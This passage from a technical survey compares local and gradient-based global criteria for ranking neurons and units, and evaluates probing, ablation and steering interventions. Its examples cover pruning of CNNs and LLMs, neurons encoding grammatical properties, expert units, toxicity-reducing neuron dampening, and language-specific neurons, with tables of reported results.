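Zhuang and colleagues object to two simpler criteria. Many pruning methods keep the units that best preserve a layer's original output. Such methods can keep units that have nothing to do with the classes, because they treat all parts of the layer's output as worth preserving. The loss at the end of the network does reflect the classes, but Zhuang and colleagues consider it impractical for choosing units in early layers of a very deep network. Their method combines a local measure with a class-related one:

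loss = L_M + λ L_S

L_M is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the pruned layer's output is from the original. L_S is the classification loss of the extra classifier, and λ sets its weight. The method first trains the network further with the extra loss and the final loss. It then starts each layer with no units and repeatedly adds the unit with the largest gradient of the combined loss, adjusting the weights of the chosen units after each addition.

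They tested different values of λ by removing 30 per cent of the channels (feature maps) from ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Before fine-tuning, the pruned network's test error was 12.24 per cent with reconstruction error alone, 8.28 per cent with the class loss alone and 7.84 per cent with both. The original network's error was 6.20 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the class loss, but preserving the layer's output still helped a little.

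Further training reduces the advantage of a good criterion. In a test that removed about half of the parameters and then retrained the network, the error rose by 0.31 points with the full method and by 0.63 points with randomly chosen channels.

Each extra classifier works much like a probe and is separate from the layers that normally process the units' activations. Zhuang and colleagues also train the network so that this classifier performs well. That suits pruning, but it changes the network whose units a researcher might want to understand.

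### Local and global pruning of language models

Engineers face the same choice between local and global criteria when they prune large language models. Most of their methods don't contrast a class with other inputs, and many remove single weights instead of units. But the popular ones also judge each layer separately. They look for a pruned weight matrix W′ that keeps the layer's output close to the original on sample text:

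minimise ‖WX − W′X‖²

Here X contains the layer's inputs. SparseGPT solves this problem approximately, while the simpler Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activation it receives. *StructPrune* (2025) attributes the focus on local pruning to limited memory, since local methods can process one layer at a time.

Small errors in each layer can add up across the model. *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) proves that a larger reconstruction error in one layer raises the lower bound on the error in the next. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) adds that reconstruction error is only a stand-in for the loss that matters. But errors do not always grow, because later layers can compensate for part of an earlier layer's error, as *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) describes.

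*From Local to Global* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. Its global method removes whole attention heads and units. It multiplies each weight by the gradient of the model's loss, adds up the results for each head or unit, and ranks them across the whole model. The local method is a version of Wanda that removes whole structures. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia text after pruning. Before pruning, it was 12.2.

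| Share removed | Local | Global, all at once | Global, in many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 22.7 | 17.9 | 17.0 |
| 30 per cent | 35.4 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| 40 per cent | 51.9 | 53.5 | 34.5 |
| 50 per cent | 81.5 | 159.5 | 64.1 |

Pruning in a single step worked well when few structures were removed but failed badly when half were, probably because the gradients describe the intact model and become misleading once much of it is missing. Recomputing the scores after each small removal largely fixed this. The global method usually did better in other models too, although the local method was slightly better for Llama-2-13B at 20 per cent.

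Even with these global scores, attention heads often scored about ten times as high as units in the other layers, so Wang and colleagues normalised the two types separately, which improved accuracy.

The global method's results depended heavily on the text used to compute the loss. With 40 per cent of its structures removed, Llama-2-13B averaged 55.5 per cent on seven tests of everyday reasoning when the global method used general web text, compared with 58.2 per cent for the local method. The global method reached 61.7 per cent with examples from the tests' training data, and 63.3 per cent when the loss also compared right and wrong answers. The local method gained less than 1 point from the same examples because it uses them only as inputs and ignores whether the model answers correctly. Tracing importance back from the output therefore helps most when the researcher chooses an output that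 reflects the task.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, compared local and global pruning of single weights. For each weight w, they estimate the damage from removing it as

score = ½ v w²

where v is a running average of the squared gradient. They rank all weights together, remove them gradually and train the model throughout. The table gives the perplexity of Llama-2-7B, which was 5.5 before pruning.

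| Share of weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then retraining | Global, with training throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | 26.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90 per cent | 1,514 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95 per cent | 5,619 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99 per cent | Failed | 35.5 | 19.7 |

With 70 per cent of the weights removed, retraining nearly eliminated the disadvantage of local pruning. The gap became large only with extreme pruning, and the ranking doesn't account for all of it, because the global method also removed weights gradually, while SparseGPT removed them all before retraining. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) likewise ranks all weights together using gradients of the final loss, which avoids deciding in advance how many to remove from each layer.

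### Evidence in favour of local measures

Jamshidi and Shvets (2026) report in *PALS* that gradients can be a worse guide than activations to how much to prune from each layer. They used Wanda to choose which weights to remove within each layer of Llama-2-7B, with an overall target of 50 per cent. Perplexity was 12.9 when every layer lost the same share of its weights and 24.4 when the shares were random. Setting the shares by each layer's highest activations gave 11.0, compared with 47.3 for the size of the gradients and 38.6 for gradients multiplied by weights.

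This is weak evidence against tracing importance back from the output. The gradients only set how much of each layer to prune, not which weights to remove, and most of the alternatives were run only once. Using activations to set these amounts barely helped Llama-3-8B and didn't help Mistral-7B. The published formula also contradicts the description of the method, because it removes more weights from layers with higher importance scores. If the code follows the formula, the gradient results could mean that the method pruned the wrong layers hardest.

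Another argument for local measures is that reconstruction error can track a model's performance. *OMP-MoE* (2026) prunes parts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model that uses only some of its components for each word. As the share removed rose from 0 to 75 per cent, total reconstruction error rose from 0 to 17.0 and average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 68.2 to 42.9 per cent. A straight line fitted to the five pairs of error and accuracy values explains about 95 per cent of the variation in accuracy. But heavier pruning worsens almost any measure of damage, so this correlation does not show that a lower reconstruction error identifies the better of two models pruned by the same amount.

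*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) adjusts the remaining weights after pruning to restore the original activations. For Llama-3-8B with two of every four weights removed, perplexity was 19.2 when the output of each weight matrix was restored separately and 10.7 when larger parts of the model were treated together. Most of the improvement came from including a non-linear step in each part. A criterion may therefore need to consider what happens just after a layer, but not always everything up to the output.

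### What tracing back costs

Gradient times activation adds a backward pass to the forward pass that records the activations, and it keeps the intermediate activations in memory. Conductance repeats both passes at every step along the path, and Khakzar and colleagues used 50 steps for a closely related score. Ablation takes a separate run for each unit.

Scores that take longer to compute are not always more accurate. Shrikumar and colleagues compared several on a small network for handwritten digits. Conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100. Multiplying the gradient by the activation's difference from a reference value took 14 seconds and predicted the effect of ablating a group of units about as well as conductance did. They warn that this may not hold for other networks, where saturation could matter more. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and was the most accurate,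 but it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

Wang and colleagues needed 126 minutes to prune the language model Llama-2-7B in 112 steps, while the local version of Wanda took 7 minutes to produce four models. Each step left a usable smaller model, so the time per model was similar, but an engineer who needs only one would wait much longer with the global method. Using less text could shorten the wait, since accuracy changed by less than 1 point with 1 per cent of the usual examples.

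A local score can be good enough when an engineer removes only a small part of a network and then retrains it, since training can repair many poor choices. It can also work in the last layer before the output if the outgoing weights are similar, though even there the weights are easy to include. The difference between a unit's average activations for the two groups of inputs, multiplied by its outgoing weight, is its contribution to the difference in the output's average summed input. This is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 for A and 1 × 2 = 2.0 for B. The calculation needs no gradients and ranks B first, but it would still give zero to a suppressor whose average activation is the same for both groups.

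## Information a neuron carries and information the model uses

Researchers can test activation-based scores directly in a language model by altering the top-ranked neurons and seeing how the model's words change. Many of these tests concern grammatical properties, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or a noun is plural. A probe can usually recover such a property from a layer's activations, but the neurons that help the probe most may not be the ones that later layers use.

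### Three rankings for a property

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compares three ways to rank neurons. A neuron here is one of the 768 numbers a layer uses to represent a word.

The linear ranking comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* by Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018). They train a probe that predicts the property from a weighted sum of all the neurons, then rank the neurons by the size of their weights. Training minimises

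loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |w| + λ₂ Σ w²

The first sum runs over the words in the data, and the other two run over the probe's weights w. The λ₁ penalty pushes most weights to zero, so only a few neurons keep substantial weight. The λ₂ penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information. Suppose the probe needs a total weight of 2 on two duplicate neurons. The sum of absolute weights is 2 however the probe divides that total, but the sum of squares is 4 if one neuron takes all the weight and 2 if they share it equally. The ranking of duplicates therefore depends partly on the penalties.

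The Gaussian ranking assumes that activations are normally distributed for each value of the property. It starts with the neuron that best predicts the property on its own, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction.

Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, Probeless, needs no probe. It scores neuron j by

score = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|

where q_j(z) is the neuron's average activation on words with value z, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If a neuron averages 0, 1 and 3 on three grammatical cases, its score is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the score is simply the difference between the averages, without its sign.

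### Separating the ranking from the probe

Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on only its top neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov point out that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as the ranking, so it can make a ranking look better or worse than it is. They therefore tested every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian probe. They also tested each ranking in reverse, and a random ranking.

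The experiments used M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and tested 156 combinations of language, property and layer, drawn from nine languages, 13 grammatical properties and three layers. In almost half of these, all three rankings beat the random one, which beat all the reversed ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. For some properties, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. For others, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian probe.

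The Gaussian probe may succeed partly by memorising words. To check this, Antverg and Belinkov gave each word an arbitrary label and measured how well the probes learned these labels. When the probes used more than a few neurons, the gap between accuracy on the real property and accuracy on the arbitrary labels was larger for the linear probe than for the Gaussian probe.

Comparing rankings with the same probe is fairer. Even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with the linear ranking when few neurons were used, though the linear ranking was better for larger sets. The mean-difference ranking usually came third.

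High probe accuracy is also weak evidence that a ranking found special neurons, because randomly chosen neurons can also give high accuracy. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes to recognize parts of speech from neurons in BERT. With 30 neurons, accuracy was 91 to 95 per cent for four ranking methods and 81 per cent for randomly chosen neurons. With 100 neurons, it was 95 to 98 per cent for the ranking methods and 92 per cent for randomly chosen neurons.

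Fan and colleagues instead propose judging a ranking by how well it agrees with other rankings. Of the six rankings they compared, the mean-difference ranking agreed best with the rest. But all six methods use only activations and labels, so they could all give high ranks to neurons that later layers don't use.

### Changing the model's words

Antverg and Belinkov tested which neurons M-BERT uses by altering the top-ranked neurons in one layer, running the remaining layers as usual and recording the word the model produced. They left every input word visible, so the model only had to repeat the word it received. This part of the study covered English, Spanish and French.

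Setting neurons to zero was not informative. Zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually caused no additional errors. Zeroing more mostly made the model produce common words such as "and", and eventually stray punctuation, instead of the same word in another tense or number. Sometimes zeroing the bottom-ranked neurons changed a word's tense or number more often than zeroing the top-ranked ones.

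One possible reason is that zero can lie between a neuron's average activations for the two values of a property. Setting the neuron to zero then doesn't push the model towards either value, and the model can still get the right one from the other neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov therefore tried moving activations towards the average for a different value:

new activation = old activation + c_j [q_j(z′) − q_j(z)]

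The coefficient c_j is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the last. Suppose the top-ranked neuron averages 0.2 on present-tense verbs and 0.5 on past-tense ones. To turn a present-tense verb into a past-tense one, the intervention would raise that neuron's activation by 8 × 0.3 = 2.4. The test counted how often the model changed only the intended property, for example by turning "makes" into "made". A change to "prepared" did not count, because it is a different verb.

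For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 neurons of the mean-difference ranking changed the gender and nothing else in 37 per cent of words. The model's overall error rate was 49 per cent, so some words also changed in other ways. Zeroing the same 50 neurons did not change gender alone in any word, and the error rate was 1 per cent.

The table shows results for layer 12. Each percentage is the share of words in which only the intended property changed, and the number in brackets is how many neurons Antverg and Belinkov had moved when the share levelled off.

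| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |

The mean-difference ranking had the highest share in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer, and the linear ranking had the highest in the other five. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the mean-difference ranking was ahead in 11 combinations and the linear ranking in eight, and they tied in five. The Gaussian ranking was never the best for changing a property, although it was the best for reading one from a few neurons.

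However, this comparison favours the mean-difference ranking. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages, and gives the largest coefficients to the top-ranked neurons. With a coefficient of 8, a neuron whose averages differ by 0.5 moves by 4, while one whose averages differ by 0.05 moves by 0.4. For a property with two values, no other ranking can produce a larger total movement with the same number of neurons. A fairer test would equalise total movement across rankings.

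The top neurons also move eight times the distance between their averages, which can take them far outside their normal range. Grant and colleagues describe the same problem for other interventions. Random disruption would rarely change only a word's gender, so the experiment still shows that later layers respond to these neurons in a way specific to the property, but it does not show that the model depends on any one of them.

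### Why removal studies seem to conflict

Earlier studies removed neurons instead of moving them. Leavitt and Morcos contrast two of these and call their findings "challenging to reconcile". In one, by Dalvi and colleagues, removing neurons selective for linguistic properties did more damage than removing less selective ones. In the other, removing a well-known sentiment neuron had little effect.

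Dalvi and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. Some translated between languages, and others predicted the next word. For a model that translated from English, they trained a probe to recognize parts of speech and ranked the neurons by the probe's weights. They then kept only the top or bottom 10 per cent of neurons. They tested the original probe with the others set to zero, and trained a new probe on just the neurons they had kept.

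| Neurons kept | Accuracy of original probe | Accuracy of retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5% | – |
| Top 10 per cent | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10 per cent | 15.8% | 80.6% |

Retraining the probe reduced the accuracy gap between the top and bottom neurons from 54 points to 8.5, so the bottom neurons carried plenty of information that the original probe barely used. Even the accuracy with all neurons is less impressive than it looks, because giving each word its most frequent part of speech is already right 91.6 per cent of the time.

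These figures describe the probe, but Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the translation model itself. They used a second ranking, which scores neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with those of their closest match in a separately trained model. Removing the top 50 neurons in this ranking, 2.5 per cent of the total, lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5.

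Removing neurons in order of their importance for parts of speech did less damage to translation than removing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. So the neurons most informative about parts of speech were useful for translation, but the model depended more on others. The test measured only overall translation quality, so it didn't show whether the damage was mainly grammatical.

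In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units. When they fixed the unit at 1 while the network generated text, the network tended to write positive reviews, and at −1 it tended to write negative ones. They give examples of this but no success rate, and some of the negative reviews contain positive sentences.

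Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a sentiment classifier depends on this unit. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on IMDB and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 91.77% |
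| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 91.46% |

They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most did better than a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron, so a lot of information about sentiment must lie outside that neuron. Still, it is remarkable that a single unit performs nearly as well as 100 others.

The studies conflict much less when we consider what the researchers removed the neurons from. Donnelly and Roegiest trained a new classifier each time, so it could learn to rely on other units. Their result shows that the sentiment neuron's information is redundant for classifying reviews, but because they did not change the language model, we can't tell whether it uses the neuron when it writes. Dalvi and colleagues found the large gap when the probe could not adapt. Their retrained probes, like Donnelly and Roegiest's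 classifiers, recovered much of the lost accuracy from other neurons.

Retraining would also restore the performance of a readout that needs both of the hypothetical duplicates A and B. Dalvi and colleagues also removed a much larger share of the neurons, taking out 90 per cent in the probe test, whereas Donnelly and Roegiest removed one of 4,096.

How damage is measured also matters, as it did for image classifiers. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) examined recurrent networks that assign labels to text. Dropping an arbitrary neuron hardly changed overall accuracy, but dropping neurons that specialised in a label made the network clearly worse at that label.

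Later research looks for sentiment in combinations of neurons. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a direction in GPT-2 small's running sum that represents sentiment, and compares it with each neuron's outgoing weights. Most neurons barely write to this direction, but a few write to it strongly. One of these responds to negative words after a contraction with "not", and another to phrases such as "not hesitate". A neuron can therefore help update the model's sentiment estimate in particular phrases without tracking the sentiment of a whole text.

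### Expert units that induce a concept

The best evidence for activation-based scores in language models comes from neurons that detect a topic or style. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) call these neurons expert units in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*. They run a model on sentences with and without a concept, take each neuron's highest activation in each sentence, and rank the neurons by average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve).

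To induce the concept, they fix the top units at their average values for sentences that contain it. In GPT2-L, which has 414,720 units of the relevant kind, fixing 60 units for "bird" made the model mention house sparrows in a story that began "Once upon a time". With 200 units fixed, the text broke down into repetitions of the word "bird".

Suau and colleagues also tested whether they could offset gender bias in a smaller version of GPT-2. They used 1,037 sentence openings about people in various occupations and fixed more and more units for "woman" or "man" until the model was equally likely to continue with "she" or "he". This took a median of about 15 units for "woman" and four for "man". They compared the fluency of the resulting text with that of text from two other steering methods, using another language model to measure perplexity.

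| Method | Perplexity when inducing "woman" | Perplexity when inducing "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

FUDGE uses a separate classifier to adjust the probability of each next word, while PPLM-BoW uses gradients to push the model's activations towards chosen words. Each had only one target word, "woman" or "man", and Suau and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list might have helped both methods.

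A further test checked whether the ranking mattered. For the opening "The nurse said that", fixing the top 30 units for "man" raised the probability of "he" more than fixing lower-ranked groups of 30 or random sets did. The same was true of "she" after "The doctor said that". The effect generally weakened further down the ranking, but in each case it rose again for one group between ranks 91 and 150, so the top 30 had missed some useful units.

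Setting expert units to zero did not remove a concept from the text. Redundancy would produce this asymmetry between turning units on and turning them off, because forcing a few units on can add a strong signal, but turning them off leaves the same information elsewhere in the model.

Units that detect a topic probably affect the output because each word a language model produces becomes part of its next input, and recognizing that a text is about birds helps the model continue on that subject. A unit that detects a grammatical property is less certain to affect the output, since the model may need that property only at certain points in a sentence.

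### Weakening neurons that detect toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) returned to the problem of removing a concept in *Whispering Experts*. They ran language models on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments and computed the ROC area for each neuron outside the attention layers. Their method, AURA, multiplies the output of every neuron with a ROC area above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2 (ROC area − 0.5)

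The method silences a perfect detector and leaves a neuron at chance level unchanged. If the invented units U and V detected toxic text with ROC areas of 0.55 and 0.92, their scaling factors would be 0.90 and 0.16.

The researchers had the models continue 5,000 prompts and used a separate classifier to score the toxicity of the continuations. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The table compares AURA with setting the best detectors to zero.

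| Model | Toxicity, unaltered | Toxicity, zeroing | Toxicity, AURA | Perplexity, unaltered | Perplexity, zeroing | Perplexity, AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 28.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.0 |

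AURA reduced toxicity in every model, usually at a small cost in fluency. In GPT2-XL, it also did better than DExperts, a method that steers the model with two additional language models. DExperts lowered toxicity only to 0.321 and raised perplexity by 1.5. People who compared the texts judged those from AURA to be about half as toxic as those from the unaltered models.

Zeroing worked better than AURA in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but in Llama-2-7B it lowered the average score on five common-sense reasoning tests from 53.1 to 48.9 per cent, while AURA lowered it only to 52.9 per cent. Zeroing also requires choosing the right number of neurons, which Suau and colleagues did separately for each model. In MPT-7B, zeroing more than 2,000 neurons increased both perplexity and toxicity, and zeroing every neuron with a ROC area above 0.5 raised perplexity to over 1,000.

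The strongest evidence that the score selected relevant neurons is the comparison with random ones. Weakening random sets of neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity, while halving the activations of a well-chosen set of top detectors cut toxicity by a factor of 2.3.

This success doesn't show that any single neuron is important for toxicity. AURA alters a large share of the model's neurons, since about half would have a ROC area above 0.5 even if they were unrelated to toxicity. It would barely weaken most of those. The result supports using the score to spread a small change across many neurons, which is easier than finding the few that the model can't do without.

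The choice of example sentences also limits the method. AURA did not work against some instructions that told a model to be unethical or foolish, possibly because the toxic comments used to score the neurons did not cover those ideas.

### Interventions in newer studies

Studies from 2026 use interventions designed to avoid some of these problems. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sets the neurons for one concept to the 99th percentile of their usual activations and those for another to the 1st. This keeps each neuron within its normal range, unlike moving it by eight times the difference between its averages. The study separately measures the effects on a probe and on the model's generated answer. Changing neurons that a probe relies on will almost inevitably change the probe's prediction, so only the generated answer can show whether the model uses them.

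Other designs make it easier to tell a specific effect from general disruption. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) both weakens and amplifies neurons that are more active when a model invents references. If these neurons help cause the errors, the two changes should have opposite effects. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) chooses neurons in the same models using four activation-based scores and random selection, which allows a direct comparison of the scores.

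*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) replaces neuron activations in small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with zero, an average, or values from a different prompt. It measures how far the correct word's logit is ahead of a wrong alternative's, so it can detect effects too small to change the answer. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* also trains classifiers on the neurons whose suppression matters most, to test whether neurons that the model uses are good for reading the property.

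Even a ranking based on expected effects can be wrong about single neurons. A first-order estimate assumes that effects grow in proportion to the change. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) used one to find the 16 neurons predicted to raise the correct word's logit most, then tested a sample of them. Some lowered the logit instead. The logit also did not change in proportion to the intervention's strength, and the best strength varied widely between neurons, even after scaling by the difference between their average activations. Applying one strength to all neurons can therefore underestimate some and push others too far.

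## Language-specific neurons in large language models

Languages are convenient for testing neuron scores because a text's language is rarely in doubt, text is plentiful, and researchers can switch off the neurons for one language and measure the damage to the others. Since 2024, several groups have used activations to select language-specific neurons in large language models, then tested whether the models depend on them. Their results conflict, partly because they measured damage in different ways.

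### How the entropy score works

The best-known score is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons*. It takes four steps.

1. Run the model on text in each language and record the share of tokens (words or word pieces) on which each neuron's activation is positive. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages.
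2. Divide each neuron's shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the normalised shares p′ over all languages k:

   LAPE = −Σ p′_k log p′_k

4. Keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each one to every language in which its original share exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each of the other six languages. Dividing each share by the total, 72 per cent, gives 0.83 for French and 0.03 for each other language, and the entropy of these values is 1.08 bits. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, 2.81 bits.

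The threshold is necessary because normalising hides how often a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on one French token in 10,000 and never in other languages has an entropy of 0. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation shares. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, a neuron therefore had to be active on more than 51.5 per cent of the tokens in at least one language.

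A neuron that serves more than one language can also have a low score. If the neuron in the example were also active on 60 per cent of Spanish tokens, its entropy would be 1.49 bits, still well below the maximum. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE counts such shared neurons as specific to each of their languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the result also depends on the cut-offs.

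### Switching the neurons off

When Tang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in several models, perplexity rose mainly in the language whose neurons they had switched off. Selecting neurons by average activation instead of activation share caused more damage to other languages. Tang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 70B answer general questions and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers from 1 to 10. With all neurons on, the ratings ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese. The table shows how much each rating changed.

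| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
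| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

Switching off the selected neurons clearly did more damage than switching off random ones, but the damage was less specific to the target language than the perplexity results suggest. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating (by 1.62) more than the Spanish rating (by 1.50), and switching off the Vietnamese neurons hurt Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which may reflect the characters they have in common.

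Without its neurons for simplified Chinese, the model could still answer a question about climbing Mount Everest, but it wrote in traditional characters mixed with English. It had apparently processed the question correctly but lost control over how to write the answer. Conversely, raising neurons to their average activation for Indonesian increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40 to 99 per cent.

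In LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE assigned only 836 neurons to English, compared with between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of the other languages. In LLaMA-2 7B, it assigned only 95 to English. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it makes up about 90 per cent of the training data. But the score could also be missing English neurons that don't fit its definition of activity.

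### No gain from adjusting the neurons

If a model has neurons for Hindi, adjusting them might improve its Hindi. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them in other languages while altering the neurons for the test language. The tasks were XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and XQuAD, which asks questions about a passage.

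They selected neurons with LAPE and with a score of their own, Activation Probability 90p, which counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile instead of zero. The new score doesn't depend on which other languages are in the comparison, so it also doesn't measure how a neuron's responses differ between languages. The two scores selected largely different neurons.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with neurons selected by LAPE. The XNLI figures are percentages of correct answers, and the XQuAD figures are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference.

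| Test | Unaltered | Neurons at their average | Neurons at their 90th percentile | Neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| XQuAD, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 |

Across both models and both scores, no intervention raised XNLI accuracy by more than 0.6 points. A few XQuAD results improved, by as much as 5 points for Chinese with the alternative score, but many others fell sharply. With so many settings, some would probably improve by chance. Training only the selected neurons and the attention layers didn't help either, and training randomly selected neurons instead gave similar results.

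These results don't show that the neurons are unimportant. A model can depend on a neuron that already works as well as it can, so changing its activation can only do harm. Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity without a matching loss in task performance. This holds for XNLI, but zeroing LAPE's neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 23 points in Llama 3.1 and by 16 to 33 points in Mistral Nemo. The tasks may differ because XNLI only requires choosing a label, while an XQuAD answer must contain the right words in the test language.

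### Selecting neurons by relevance

In January 2026, Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argued that researchers should call a neuron language-specific only if removing it hurts that language more than others. Their method uses relevance propagation to trace the model's output back to each neuron. It then looks at how a neuron's relevance R varies over many texts in one language and computes the kurtosis:

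kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ is the average relevance and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts produce extreme values. The method normalises the values within each layer, then selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language.

Le and Li masked neurons in LLaMA2-7B by setting their outputs to zero. They compared CRANE with LAPE and random selection, and report masking the same number of neurons for each method. The main tests were MMLU for English, C-Eval for Chinese and Belebele for Vietnamese, all multiple choice with four options.

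| Neurons masked | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4579 | 0.3470 | 0.3722 | – |
| English, LAPE | 0.4576 | 0.3351 | 0.3711 | 0.0013 |
| English, random | 0.4249 | 0.3180 | 0.3678 | 0.1270 |
| English, CRANE | 0.3483 | 0.2801 | 0.2811 | 0.3328 |
| Vietnamese, LAPE | 0.4553 | 0.3380 | 0.3833 | 0.0000 |
| Vietnamese, random | 0.4486 | 0.3269 | 0.3600 | 0.0603 |
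| Vietnamese, CRANE | 0.3517 | 0.2816 | 0.2233 | 0.4747 |
| Chinese, LAPE | 0.4589 | 0.3410 | 0.3778 | 0.0337 |
| Chinese, random | 0.4375 | 0.3165 | 0.3600 | 0.1531 |
| Chinese, CRANE | 0.4366 | 0.3314 | 0.3344 | 0.0779 |

LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of two ratios. The first is the target language's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in any other language. The second is the target language's loss divided by its original score. For CRANE's Vietnamese neurons, these are 0.1489 / (0.1489 + 0.1062) = 0.58 and 0.1489 / 0.3722 = 0.40, which gives a LangSpec-F1 of 0.47.

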